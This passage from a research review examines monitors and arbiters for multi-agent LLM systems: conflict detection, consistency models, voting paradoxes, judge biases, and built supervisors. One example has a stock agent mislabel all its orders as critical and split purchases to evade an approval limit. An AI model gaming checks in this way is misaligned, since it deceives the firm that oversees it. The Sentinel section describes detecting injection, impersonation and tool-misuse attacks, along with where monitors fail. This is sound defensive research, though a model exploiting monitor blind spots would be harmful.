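Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favours the calculation, which was given the constraint explicitly, while the model had to infer it from text. Recognising that four separate questions cover every possibility is the harder part of a monitor's job. Current models can do this. A planner built on a strong reasoning model left no inconsistency in 200 trials. It could question specialists repeatedly before submitting an answer, and it needed nearly seven times as many calls as asking each specialist once.

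Most of these tests were simulations with randomly assigned questions, so the percentages are not failure rates for working systems. Consistent estimates can also still be wrong. Subtracting equal shares treats all four specialists as equally mistaken. Deciding whether a monitor should trust one of them instead is part of arbitration.

### Numerical conflicts planted in documents

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, tested whether agents notice contradictions in a more realistic task. They used 11 document-review tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. In each task, agents examine company documents before a business deal and report anything that should worry the client. The researchers planted 73 numerical conflicts by changing a recurring figure, such as a company's annual revenue, in some folders but not others.

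The agents received the ordinary instructions, with no warning about the planted conflicts. The final report counted as a detection only if it pointed out the discrepancy, said that someone needed to resolve it, and compared the figures correctly. Another language model graded the reports.

The experiment tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 under three policies. With no delegation, a single agent read the documents and wrote the report. With optional delegation, a lead agent could read documents itself and could also create workers. With required delegation, workers read separate parts of the collection, and the lead wrote the report without access to the documents. Each model completed every task twice under each policy, which gives 438 chances per policy to detect a conflict. Spending was similar under all three policies.

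| Delegation | Agents had read both figures | Lead had both figures | Report contained both figures | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 50.2% | 18.3% | 16.2% |
| Optional | 62.8% | 54.8% | 25.8% | 24.2% |
| Required | 68.7% | 24.4% | 15.8% | 13.2% |

Requiring delegation helped the agents find the evidence but not the conflicts. Most of the loss occurred when workers reported to the lead. In 301 cases the workers had between them read both figures, but their reports contained both in only 106 of those cases (35.2%). A worker that has seen only one revenue figure has no reason to think it important, so it may leave the figure out of its summary.

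The team also flagged a larger share of conflicts when one worker had read both figures. It flagged 34.2% of the 111 conflicts where this happened, while a single agent working without delegation flagged 22.5% of them. In 190 conflicts, the figures were split between workers. The team flagged 10.0% of these, and the single agent flagged 18.9%.

Better summaries would not have solved the whole problem, because the lead missed many conflicts even when it received both figures. It flagged 72.2% of these conflicts when both figures came from the same worker, but only 17.1% when they came from different workers. A worker that reports both figures may have already noticed the conflict and pointed it out, which would make the lead's task much easier.

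A lead that receives summaries is therefore not an omniscient monitor, and its failures are weak evidence of how one would perform. The single agent is a closer comparison because it did all the reading itself, but it also missed most conflicts. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna saw both figures in 69.9% of cases and flagged 15.8%. Having both figures in its context did not ensure that the model compared them and reported the difference. A monitor told to look for contradictions might do better than an agent writing a broad report, but the experiment did not include such a monitor.

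All three models did best when delegation was optional, though not always because of the workers. The two GPT models created workers in fewer than half their runs, and those workers reported both figures in only 1 of 146 cases per model. Claude Haiku 5.5 always created workers and improved the most, from 15.8% with no delegation to 30.1%. It also did slightly better with required delegation than with none, while both GPT models did worse.

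Detection fell overall from 16.2% to 13.2%, a difference of 13 cases out of 438. Because the difference is small and comes from only 11 tasks and two runs per model, it is weak evidence that required delegation reduces detection. The loss between workers and lead is much larger and appeared in all three models. But required delegation changed several things at once, since it also divided the documents and barred the lead from reading them. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving agents identical evidence and varying only who receives it, which would separate these effects.

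A shared memory can preserve both figures instead of relying on summaries. *StateFuse* (2026) describes one that keeps conflicting claims side by side and marks them as conflicting. In tests on tasks with contradictory facts, StateFuse and a simpler store that kept multiple values exposed the contradiction every time, while a raw log and a store that kept only one value per fact never did. All four led to equally accurate answers, largely because the latest fact was often the correct one. In the document reviews, neither figure was marked as newer or more reliable, so a rule that kept only the latest one would have hidden the conflict that the client needed to know about.

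### Why the pattern of cooperation is not enough

Reading everything takes a lot of resources, so a monitor might record only which agents act, what they produce and who uses it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, show what such a monitor must miss. They call this record a cooperation graph. Its points are actions and products, such as messages, plans or test results, and its arrows show which of them led to which.

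A monitor might check whether work is sound and whether assignments are stable. Work is sound if every claim about it that still matters, such as "this task is finished", is supported by recorded actions and valid evidence. An assignment is stable if giving the task to another available agent would not improve the expected result by more than a set amount.

Suppose the monitor sees only the graph's points and arrows, without any labels. In the budget case, the buying agent sends an invoice, and the finance agent checks it and then pays. In one run the check confirms that the parts arrived, while in another the finance agent approves the invoice without any evidence. Both runs have the same points and arrows, but the claim that the firm owes the money is justified only in the first.

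The monitor receives the same input in both runs, so it must give the same answer. If it approves both, it approves unsupported work, so it is not sound. If it approves neither, it fails to approve properly supported work, so it is not complete. The theorem generalises this to any two states that have graphs of the same shape but differ in one of the two properties. No monitor that receives only the shape can be both sound and complete for that property.

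The theorem holds however intelligent the monitor is, because the missing information is not in the input. It applies only to monitors that see just the bare shape, so it does not show that a monitor needs to see everything. Even a monitor that sees only the shape can be useful if the firm accepts some false alarms or missed faults.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also measured how well monitors with partial views could detect faults in simulated tasks. They scored detection from 0 to 1, with missed faults and false alarms both lowering the score. A monitor with the labelled history of events scored 0.81 for unsupported work and 0 for poor assignments. One with only the record of tasks and assignments scored 0 for unsupported work and 1 for poor assignments. A monitor with both records and the evidence linking them scored 1 for both faults, as expected, since the two faults are defined in terms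 of exactly that information.

Complete records can still contain false evidence. In another test, the researchers weakened the component that checked results so that it accepted wrong ones 65% of the time. The monitor's overall score for soundness and assignment fell only from 0.818 to 0.812, while task performance fell from 1.000 to 0.704. The records were still consistent with one another, and the monitor had no independent way to tell that some results were wrong.

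### Whether agent memory has a formal definition of consistency

Yu, Ni and colleagues argue in their position paper *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (March 2026) that the consistency of memory shared by several agents "has not been formally defined". Computer architects have precise models of the order in which one processor's changes become visible to others. For agents, the paper divides the problem into two parts: when and in what order an agent's changes become visible to the others, and how an agent should reconcile conflicting or outdated entries when it reads them. Both parts are harder than in hardware, partly because the entries are plans, evidence and other text, and whether they conflict depends on what they mean.

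Later work defines much of what it means for agents to be consistent. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) describes an agent's operation as reading from shared memory, generating a response, and writing the result. In Khan's example, a travel agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. While it does so, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June.

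Khan calls this stale generation. It occurs when an operation i by one agent and an operation j by another involve the same entry and meet two conditions:

- i's read time < j's write time < i's write time;
- the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote.

The definition applies directly to the budget if the agents keep the balance in a shared ledger. Suppose the buying and scheduling agents both read a balance of 100 units. The scheduling agent spends 35 and writes 65 while the buying agent is still drafting its order. The buying agent then spends 40 and writes 60, so the ledger shows 60 units although only 25 remain.

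Khan defines three further faults. An agent may choose a tool that is removed before the agent uses it, rely on a result that is later withdrawn, or have its actions take effect in the wrong order. Of the five consistency levels, L0 excludes none of the faults, and each level from L1 to L4 excludes one more. Khan provides computer-checked proofs that the detectors report exactly the conditions they are designed to detect. For withdrawn results, that condition is broader than the fault, so the detector can raise false alarms when it works from ordinary logs.

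A reported fault may not have affected the outcome. For example, an agent that used an outdated date but would have booked the same hotel with the current one still counts as faulty, though it did no harm. Khan tested whether the outdated value had changed the agent's decision and found that it had in 0% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent's role.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes Khan's levels as the first formal hierarchy of consistency for systems of several language-model agents. Khan claims only that the verified software is new, and describes the faults as versions of ones long known from databases. The definitions assume a single shared store, so they don't cover agents that each keep their own copy, except for a separate result about copies that fall out of step.

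The second part of the problem, reconciling entries that conflict in meaning, still has no general definition. Kotawala's distance provides one for probabilities when somebody has stated how the questions are linked, and the database theorems provide one for exact tables. A monitor cannot use either to determine whether two paragraphs of prose contradict each other. Khan's levels do not address this either, since two documents that give different revenue figures for the same year can pass even L4, as long as every agent reads the current versions and writes its results in the right order.

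## Arbitrating disputes between agents

Once a monitor finds a conflict, it has to decide which agent gives way. The criterion for a correct decision depends on what the agents disagree about.

In a dispute over facts, the buying agent's record might show that a supplier delivered 500 valves while the finance agent's record shows 400. A ruling is correct if it matches the number of valves in the warehouse, which someone can count.

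Agents that compete for a scarce resource may agree on every fact, as in the budget case. Whether a ruling is correct then depends on the rule for sharing the money. A first-come, first-served rule would refuse the latest request, whereas a rule that puts legal obligations first might pay the insurance bill even if it arrived last.

Agents can also disagree about what an instruction means. Suppose a manager writes "no new suppliers this month", and the buying agent wants to order from a company the firm last used two years ago. A ruling is correct if it matches what the manager meant, so the monitor can ask the manager. If the manager never considered such a case, there is no earlier intention to match, and the manager's answer is a new decision.

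Disputes over goals are the hardest to settle. In Reid and colleagues' retail example, the stock agent and the cash agent are both following their instructions. A ruling between them is correct only if it follows how someone with authority over both agents has ranked the two aims.

One type of dispute can look like another. The stock agent in the retail example marked all its orders as critical, which made a conflict of goals look like a question of fact. A monitor that checked whether each order was critical would reject some false claims, but it would still have no basis for deciding how much cash is worth spending to keep the shelves full.

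### Majorities that contradict themselves

Suppose a firm pays an invoice if and only if the goods arrived (p) and match the order (q). Three agents examine the same records and vote.

| | Goods arrived (p) | Goods match the order (q) | Pay the invoice (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

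Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority view is that the goods arrived, that they match the order, and that the firm should not pay for them. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first discussed in connection with multi-judge courts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a more extreme example. Three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will support the sacrifice if the danger is serious, the device works, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three vote against, although two of the three accept each condition.

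A monitor that has read all the records and the agents' reasoning could still rule either way on the invoice. It could decide each condition by majority vote and pay, or count the agents' votes on payment itself and refuse. If someone can inspect the goods, the monitor should rely on the inspection instead of the votes. The dilemma matters when nobody can check, or when the conditions depend on judgement, such as whether a loss is bearable.

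List and Pettit prove that the problem is not specific to majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more members who judge at least p, q, "p and q", and the negation of "p and q". Each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the member also accepts any proposition on the list that follows from those already accepted). No rule for combining these judgments can guarantee group judgments with the same three properties while also meeting three conditions:

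- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such judgments.
- Anonymity: the outcome stays the same if the members exchange their sets of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The invoice votes are enough to prove this for three agents. The propositions p, q and "not both p and q" have two supporters each, so anonymity and systematicity require the same verdict on all three. If the group accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness commits it to "p and q", which implies p, a proposition it rejected. The proof does not depend on how many votes a proposition needs. If the group required unanimity, for example, it would reject all three propositions and reach no decision on payment.

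A group can avoid the problem only by giving something up, and List and Pettit discuss several ways to do so. The members can give one party the authority to decide, perhaps only when their votes conflict and subject to appeal. This abandons anonymity and supports the case for a central arbiter. They can also agree beforehand to vote only on the conditions and accept whatever follows. In the invoice case, the firm would then pay, even though two of its three agents oppose payment. This abandons systematicity and needs no arbiter, but the members may disagree about which propositions to treat as conditions. Finally, they can leave some questions undecided, which is of little use if a payment is due.

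### Two ways to merge the same views

Methods from belief merging, a field of computer science, select the permitted outcome that is closest to the agents' views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the standard framework comes from Konieczny and Pino Pérez. In the simplest case, it represents each agent's view as a string of digits, one for each yes-or-no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A set of constraints determines which strings are permitted outcomes.

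A merging rule measures the distance from each permitted outcome to each agent's view, usually by counting the digits in which the two strings differ. It then combines each outcome's distances into one score and selects the outcome with the lowest score. Suppose three agents must decide whether to hire temporary workers (the first digit) and whether to pay for express delivery (the second). Two agents oppose both (00), and one wants both (11).

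| Outcome | Distance to the two agents with 00 | Distance to the agent with 11 | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 01 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the monitor minimises the total distance, it selects 00 and the third agent loses on both questions. If it minimises the largest distance instead, every agent loses on one question, but 01 and 10 tie, so the monitor needs another rule to choose between them.

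The result of minimising the largest distance does not depend on how many agents hold each position. If 99 agents held 00 and one held 11, this rule would still select 01 or 10. Minimising the total distance would select 00, so a department could win a dispute by running more copies of its agent.

No amount of information about the agents determines which rule for settling their disputes is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares minimising total dissatisfaction to utilitarian ethics and spreading dissatisfaction evenly to egalitarian ethics. Whoever builds the monitor makes a value judgement by choosing between these rules, perhaps without noticing.

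The type of dispute should also affect the choice. A compromise can be reasonable when the dispute is over hiring and delivery. But if the digits recorded whether two parcels had arrived, the outcome 01 would mean that exactly one had, which all three agents deny.

Merging does not resolve the invoice case either. It avoids a contradiction but ends in a three-way tie. The permitted answers on p, q and payment are 111, 100, 010 and 000. The three answers the agents gave each have a total distance of 4, while 000 has a total of 5.

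Some merging rules reward exaggeration, a problem that *On Merging Strategy-Proofness* examines across many rules. Suppose two agents want no temporary workers and a third wants 20. A rule that minimises the largest distance between the outcome and any agent's request gives 10 workers. If the third agent claims to need 40, it gets the 20 it wants. A rule that minimises the total distance gives none, whatever the third agent claims. An omniscient monitor might detect the exaggeration from the agent's context, but a monitor that sees only requests has to choose a rule that does not reward it.

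### AI arbiters for prediction markets

Prediction markets provide a test of how well language models settle factual questions. These markets sell contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, so they need a mechanism, called an oracle, to decide whether it did. In a Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) compared several oracles made of language models on 1,189 yes-or-no questions from the US exchange Kalshi, all from markets that closed in May 2025 or later. The thesis took Kalshi's own decisions as the correct answers.

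The three models, GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, received the same packet of up to ten web sources for each question. In one design, they answered independently and the software counted their votes. In the other, each model also read the anonymised answers and reasoning of the other two and could change its answer before the vote.

| Design | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek-V3) | 82.42% |
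| Independent answers, majority vote | 82.93% |
| Independent answers, votes weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Answers after discussion, majority vote | 76.11% |

Answering "no" every time would have scored 59%. The best voting method answered only about 12 more questions correctly than the best single model. If the models had made their mistakes independently, majority voting should have reached about 91%, but the models often got the same questions wrong. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

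Some of these shared mistakes came from the evidence. One question asked whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 within a certain period. It did, but the sources contained only forecasts from earlier years. All three models answered "no" because no source confirmed the rise. The design required a yes or no answer even though the evidence did not settle the question.

Kota attributes the poor results after discussion to confident models that talked others out of correct answers. The thesis's counts do not support this explanation. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The results were also worse before the discussion began. Where all three models agreed from the start, they were right 80.24% of the time in the discussion design and 88.34% in the independent one, although the procedure up to that point was meant to be identical.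 Some other difference between the runs probably caused most of the drop, so the experiment is weak evidence against discussion. Kota also names one of the models inconsistently, as GPT-5 nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables.

Kota sent no cases to humans during the experiment, but worked out afterwards which ones a mixed system should send. The most useful signal was disagreement between the models. Although they read identical evidence, they split on 211 questions in the independent design, and the majority was right on only 57.82% of these. On 563 other questions, the models were unanimous and their average confidence was above the median. They got 97.87% of those right. A system that settled only these 563 questions itself would send the other 626, or 52.6% of the total, to people.

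This is a promising way to select cases for human review, but Kota chose the confidence threshold and measured its accuracy on the same questions. The experiment also included no human rulings, so it did not measure how accurate the whole system would be. The models are weaker than the best now available, so a current arbiter would probably answer more questions correctly, but models that read the same incomplete evidence could still all make the same mistake.

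### Biases of language models as judges

A language-model monitor may favour one side for reasons unrelated to the dispute. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of twelve models with human judgments of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The models tended to favour the answer they saw first, and ten of the twelve favoured longer answers more often than people did. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with an answering model from the same family, the judge favoured that model.

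The best judge agreed with people on 68.8% of verdicts. A baseline that always gave the most common verdict would have scored 66.0%, largely because people often declared a tie. On a measure that weights each kind of verdict equally, the best judge scored 49.4 and the baseline 28.3. The judges therefore detected real differences in quality, but they were far from reliable substitutes for human judgment.

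In arbitration, the same biases could favor the agent whose statement comes first, the one that writes more, or the one that runs on the same model as the monitor. Their direction can also differ between models. *Judging the Judges* found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, though all five chose the longer answer in at least 88% of cases where it was more complete. Correcting for length could therefore help one judge and make another worse, so a firm has to test its own arbiter on disputes with known answers.

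The information agents see when they vote can also influence the outcome. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, had four models answer difficult science questions and vote on the best answer. When the models could see who had written each answer, GPT-5's answer won 40.9% of the time, up from 29.8%, and the share of votes that ended in a tie rose from 14.1% to 23.2%. When they could instead see the votes already cast, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%.

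These results suggest several precautions. The software can remove the agents' names and withhold other judges' opinions until the arbiter has ruled. It can present each case twice, with the statements in a different order, and send the case to a person if the ruling changes. The firm can choose an arbiter from a different model family than the agents in the dispute. But the experiments tested how models compare answers, mostly with models from 2025 or earlier. They identify biases worth testing for, but they do not measure how biased a current monitor would be in a dispute between agents.

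### The parts of an arbitration procedure

In a usable procedure, the monitor first tells the agents which plans or claims conflict and suspends the actions that depend on them. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes keeping a disputed software release on hold until a named authority has confirmed it. If nobody can reach the authority, the system restricts what the agents can do until someone can.

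Each agent then submits its evidence and responds to the other's. A monitor that can read every agent's context could collect most of this evidence itself, but an agent may be able to explain a misleading entry or point to a source the monitor overlooked.

The monitor needs to settle disputes by a rule that the agents know in advance. *Rashomon Memory* (2026) describes an arbiter that applies a fixed rule to arguments and counterarguments. It accepts every argument that no other argument attacks, and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. Once all of an argument's attackers are rejected, the arbiter accepts that argument too. It repeats these steps until nothing changes.

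Suppose the finance agent argues that the insurance bill must be paid first because it is due on Friday. The scheduling agent replies that the insurer allows 30 extra days. The buying agent answers that those days have already run out. Nobody challenges this last claim, so the arbiter accepts it, rejects the scheduling agent's reply, and accepts the finance agent's argument.

The arbiter applies a fixed rule, so the same arguments and attacks always produce the same ruling. But language models write the arguments and decide which ones attack which, and the rule can't correct their mistakes. If two arguments attack each other and no other argument defeats either one, the arbiter accepts neither. This is likely to happen when the agents disagree about goals.

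The monitor should record its reason, the evidence and the rule it applied, so that the losing agent or a person can look for mistakes. A reviewer should check the ruling against the evidence as well as read the explanation, because a convincing reason is not enough to show that the ruling is right. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges could give reasons that supported their verdicts even when the verdicts disagreed with people's, and that asking for reasons did not consistently improve agreement.

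An appeal lets the losing side try to correct a mistake. In *RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling transactions between agents, a ruling remains provisional for a set period. An appeal during that period sends the case back for another check, along with any new evidence. The system also allows a dispute to end as "unverifiable" if no further review can settle it, an option the models in Kota's experiment did not have.

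A system can allow appeals without slowing every case. Kota describes UMA, a system that the prediction market Polymarket uses to settle its contracts. UMA accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. People challenge only about 1.5% of proposals, and holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on those.

Finally, the procedure has to deal with actions the agents have already taken. If the monitor rules against the parts order after the buying agent has placed it, someone must cancel the order and correct the balance. The scheduling agent may also have booked workers to install those parts, so the monitor needs to trace which later actions relied on the order. Rollback software can restore files and records, but some actions, such as sending a confidential document to a supplier, cannot be reversed. The firm has to delay these actions until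 the appeal period ends or accept that an appeal may come too late.

### Whether an arbiter of goals can be neutral

When a monitor rules that the retailer should keep more stock, it favours the stock agent's goal over the cash agent's. Its ruling cannot be neutral, even if it considers both sides fairly. This invites the objection that the monitor is setting the firm's policy rather than settling a dispute between the agents.

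One response is to judge only how the agents behave, which *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. When a vote is unclear or disputed, an arbiter checks whether the agents addressed all the arguments and whether any of them manipulated the process. This is modeled on Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which rules on editors' conduct and not on the truth of what they write. In the retail example, an arbiter could rule that splitting orders into lots of $9,999 evades the approval limit without deciding how much stock the firm should hold. But the two agents' goals would still be incompatible after the ruling.

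A better reply is that the agents' shared principal, the person or firm they both work for, can set the priorities beforehand. The retailer might require a cash balance of at least $50,000, then give priority to restocking its hundred best-selling products, and refer all other orders to a manager. Most disputes would then be about facts, such as the current balance or whether a product is among the top hundred. The monitor would apply the retailer's ranking without needing one of its own. For this to work fully, the retailer also has to make the less visible choices, such as whether the monitor, when it merges the agents' views, should minimise the result's total distance from those views or its largest distance from any one of them.

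No set of priorities covers every case. "Restocking", for example, might mean keeping one unit on the shelf or enough for a week. If the monitor chooses between these meanings, it is again setting policy. It should instead ask the manager and record the answer for future disputes.

The priorities may also be wrong. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) gives an invented example in which a compliance agent blocks a €340,000 payment because of old negative news reports about the recipient. A three-person panel, given 72 hours to review the case, finds that the policy is too strict because it makes no exception for companies that have since corrected their problems. An appeal process therefore needs a way to change policies as well as individual decisions.

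The reply is strongest when all the agents work for one firm. If the retailer's agent has a dispute with a supplier's agent, neither owner can set priorities for both. The owners have to agree by contract on the priorities, or at least on who will set them, before their agents start trading.

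## Supervisor and sentinel agents that have been built

Researchers designed central monitors before language-model agents existed, and one early design was more ambitious than most later ones. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2017) describes an intelligent room that tracks what the people inside it believe and want. The room is meant to correct their false beliefs, supply missing ones, and arbitrate when their goals conflict.

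### A room that perceives everything

The specification has five requirements in formal logic. All of them are common knowledge, which means everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on.

- If the room believes something and believes that a person believes the opposite, it tells that person.
- If the room believes something and believes that a person lacks this belief, it tells that person.
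- People perceive only what is in their vicinity.
- People's actions take place in their own vicinity.
- The room perceives every event and condition, and also perceives when one is absent.

In symbols, the first requirement is B(γ, t, φ) ∧ B(γ, t, B(x, t, ¬φ)) → S(γ, x, t + Δ, φ), where γ is the room, x is a person, φ is a statement and t is the time. B means "believes" and S means "tells".

The last requirement amounts to omniscience within a room. Peveler and colleagues concede that the ideal behind it may not be strictly achievable. The room they built transcribed speech from microphones and looked for a command only if the text contained a trigger word.

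They derive a property from these requirements that they call "expectation of usefulness". Suppose Ann sees an event and sees that Bob is not nearby. She knows that the room perceives everything, so she believes it has registered both the event and Bob's absence. She also knows that people perceive only what is near them, so she believes the room has inferred that Bob missed the event. She can therefore expect the room to tell him. The published proof sketch has a gap. It assumes that if Bob did not perceive the event, he does not believe it happened, but somebody might have phoned him about it.

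The demonstration used three blocks and two people. Bob sets the goal of putting block C on block B and leaves. Ann changes the goal to putting A on C, then puts it there. Bob returns and tries to move A to the table. The room infers that he still believes the old goal is current and shows him both goals side by side, with a plan for each. This took about 748 milliseconds on average.

The room has no procedure for settling conflicts between goals, because none of the five requirements covers them. In the demonstration, it treated the conflict as an outdated belief and told Bob about Ann's goal, without considering whether Ann was entitled to replace his goal. In the budget case, such a monitor would correct all three agents' balances but would not choose which purchase to drop. The requirement on missing beliefs is also too broad, because a room that perceives everything would have to tell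 everyone everything they had missed.

### Reading messages for attacks

More recent monitors observe less and have narrower aims. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) proposes a security monitor for agents that share a conversation. A Sentinel Agent reads their messages and can flag, clean up or block them, or refer them to a person. It reports to a Coordinator Agent, which can change the security rules, withdraw an agent's access or quarantine the agent.

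The Sentinel can block an attack before delivery if every message has to pass through it, but this delays all traffic. If it only listens, it causes no delay, but the other agents may read a harmful message before the Coordinator reacts.

Gosmar and Dahl built a prototype Sentinel that listens to three agents planning a trip. It compares each message with four text patterns typical of attacks and looks for suspicious behaviour, such as more than eight messages from one agent in ten seconds. A language model can also inspect the message. If the Sentinel reports a serious attack, a Coordinator discards the sender's later messages.

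They tested detection on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. The attacks included attempts to override an agent's instructions, steal data, spread false claims, misuse tools and impersonate others. The two language models were small enough to run on a laptop.

| Detector | Attacks detected, out of 500 | Harmless messages flagged, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 130 | 50 |
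| Gemma 4 12B alone | 419 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 with patterns and behaviour check | 419 | 84 |
| Qwen3 8B alone | 217 | 11 |
| Qwen3 with patterns and behaviour check | 276 | 58 |

Adding the simpler checks to Gemma 4 produced only false alarms, but adding them to Qwen3 also caught attacks the model had missed. Much of Qwen3's weakness came from the threshold for raising an alarm. Gosmar and Dahl chose a lower threshold using half the messages and tested it on the other half. Qwen3's detection rate there rose from 39.7% to 68.9%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%.

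False alarms become a bigger problem when attacks are rare. If one message in a hundred were an attack, Gemma 4 would detect about 84 of the 100 attacks in 10,000 messages at the measured rates, but would also flag about 1,130 harmless messages. Ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms, because many of the harmless test messages were designed to contain suspicious phrases. Even so, a Coordinator that quarantined an agent after every flag could soon silence most of the honest agents.

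Gemma 4 took 9.5 seconds per message on average. At that speed, a firm would need 19 copies to keep up with ten agents that together send two messages per second. Faster hardware would reduce this number.

The behaviour check needs longer conversations, so Gosmar and Dahl tested it on another 100. It detected 40 of the 50 hostile conversations but also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless ones. All 25 contained legitimate repeated questions, which the check could not distinguish from probing because it ignores what messages mean.

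These experiments measured only detection, not human review or the quality of the Coordinator's decisions, and they did not test detection of colluding agents. The prototype has no check for conflicting plans. The parts order, the workers' booking and the insurance payment would all be harmless messages, so they should not trigger a flag.

### Intervening while the agents work

SupervisorAgent, which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, is meant to reduce errors and save money. It watches exchanges between agents, between agents and their tools, and between agents and their memory. To keep costs down, a simple program screens each step and calls the supervisor, a language model, only in certain cases. In the main experiment, these were:

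- a step produced an error;
- an agent made the same tool call five times in a row, or reached a routine check every eight steps;
- a tool returned more than 3,000 characters;
- a subordinate agent delivered its final report.

The supervisor then receives the overall task, the agent's own task, its recent actions and a summary of its latest step. When it investigates inefficiency, it also gets a record of all the agents' interactions. It can approve what the agent is doing, add a hint, correct or shorten the information the agent has received, or have another agent verify the facts.

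Lin and colleagues added SupervisorAgent to Smolagent, a framework for running groups of agents, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the underlying model. They tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that often require web searches and other tools. The system answered 50.91% correctly with or without supervision, but supervision cut its average use of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) by 29.7%, from about 528,000 per question to 371,000. The lower figure includes the supervisor's own tokens, which were 15.45% of the total. Supervision added less than a minute and a half per task.

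The total was unchanged, but the supervised system answered two more of the hardest questions and two fewer of the medium ones. When the researchers switched off any one of the supervisor's three main functions, the system answered two to five fewer questions than Smolagent did alone. Differences this small could be due to chance.

Results on other tests were mixed. The supervised system solved 11 of 30 problems from a mathematics contest, up from 9, but did slightly worse on one coding benchmark and one reading benchmark. Lin and colleagues attribute such losses to the supervisor sometimes shortening text too much. This is especially risky for a consistency monitor because the shortened text may omit one of two conflicting figures, as the workers' reports did in the document reviews.

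SupervisorAgent was also tested with AWorld, a framework with its own fact-checking agent, the Guard. On 30 GAIA questions chosen because they used many tokens, AWorld answered 7 without supervision, 9 with the Guard and 11 with SupervisorAgent. SupervisorAgent used 37% fewer tokens than the Guard, but 45% more than no supervision. Whether a supervisor saves tokens therefore depends on how many the agents were wasting without it.

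SupervisorAgent could easily miss the overspend in the budget case. Three ordinary purchases cause no errors, repetition or long output, so the screening program approves them automatically. A routine check might coincide with one of them, but the supervisor would then judge the agent's efficiency, not whether the three purchases fit within the budget.

In *COCO* (2025), Liang, Gan and colleagues describe a monitor that can also make an agent redo a step. COCO watches selected agents in a workflow and saves each one's starting state and instructions. After the agent finishes, a monitoring model checks its output for errors in logic, format or content while the other agents keep working. If the monitor detects an error with high confidence, COCO restores the saved state, and the agent repeats the step with the faulty output and a diagnosis added to its instructions. The agent gets only one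 correction, which prevents an endless cycle of corrections.

The monitor may run on the same model as the agents, or on a different one in the hope that it will notice mistakes the agents' model overlooks. Liang and colleagues compared both arrangements using workflows designed automatically by a program called AFlow. The scores below are averages, out of 100, over four benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge, coding and sentence writing.

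| Agents' model | AFlow without COCO | Monitor runs on the same model | Monitor runs on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 58.5 | 63.6 |

The best result for the Qwen agents is a gain of 4.5 points, or 6.5% in relative terms. The Llama agents did considerably better with Qwen as their monitor than with Llama, but Qwen is the stronger model, so the gain may come from its ability rather than from using a different model. Llama monitored the Qwen agents about as well as Qwen did, despite being weaker, which is better evidence for cross-model checking.

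Part of COCO's gain offset a loss caused by the workflow. On the mathematics benchmark, Qwen scored 68.1 on its own, 64.0 in the AFlow workflow and 69.9 with COCO. The gain over Qwen alone was therefore only 1.8 points, compared with 8.4 points on the coding benchmark.

With Llama as the monitor, COCO took 15.0 seconds per task on average, compared with 15.6 for AFlow. But the researchers had added an analysis step to AFlow to match COCO's computation, so the similar times do not show that monitoring adds no time. With Qwen as the monitor, COCO took 22.7 seconds. Work that the other agents do while the monitor is checking may also be wasted if the monitor finds an error.

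COCO checks each agent's output against that agent's own task and saved state, so it doesn't test whether several outputs fit together. Its rollback also undoes only computation. It can make the buying agent write a new order, but it can't recall the one the supplier has already received.

### Reversing a failed workflow

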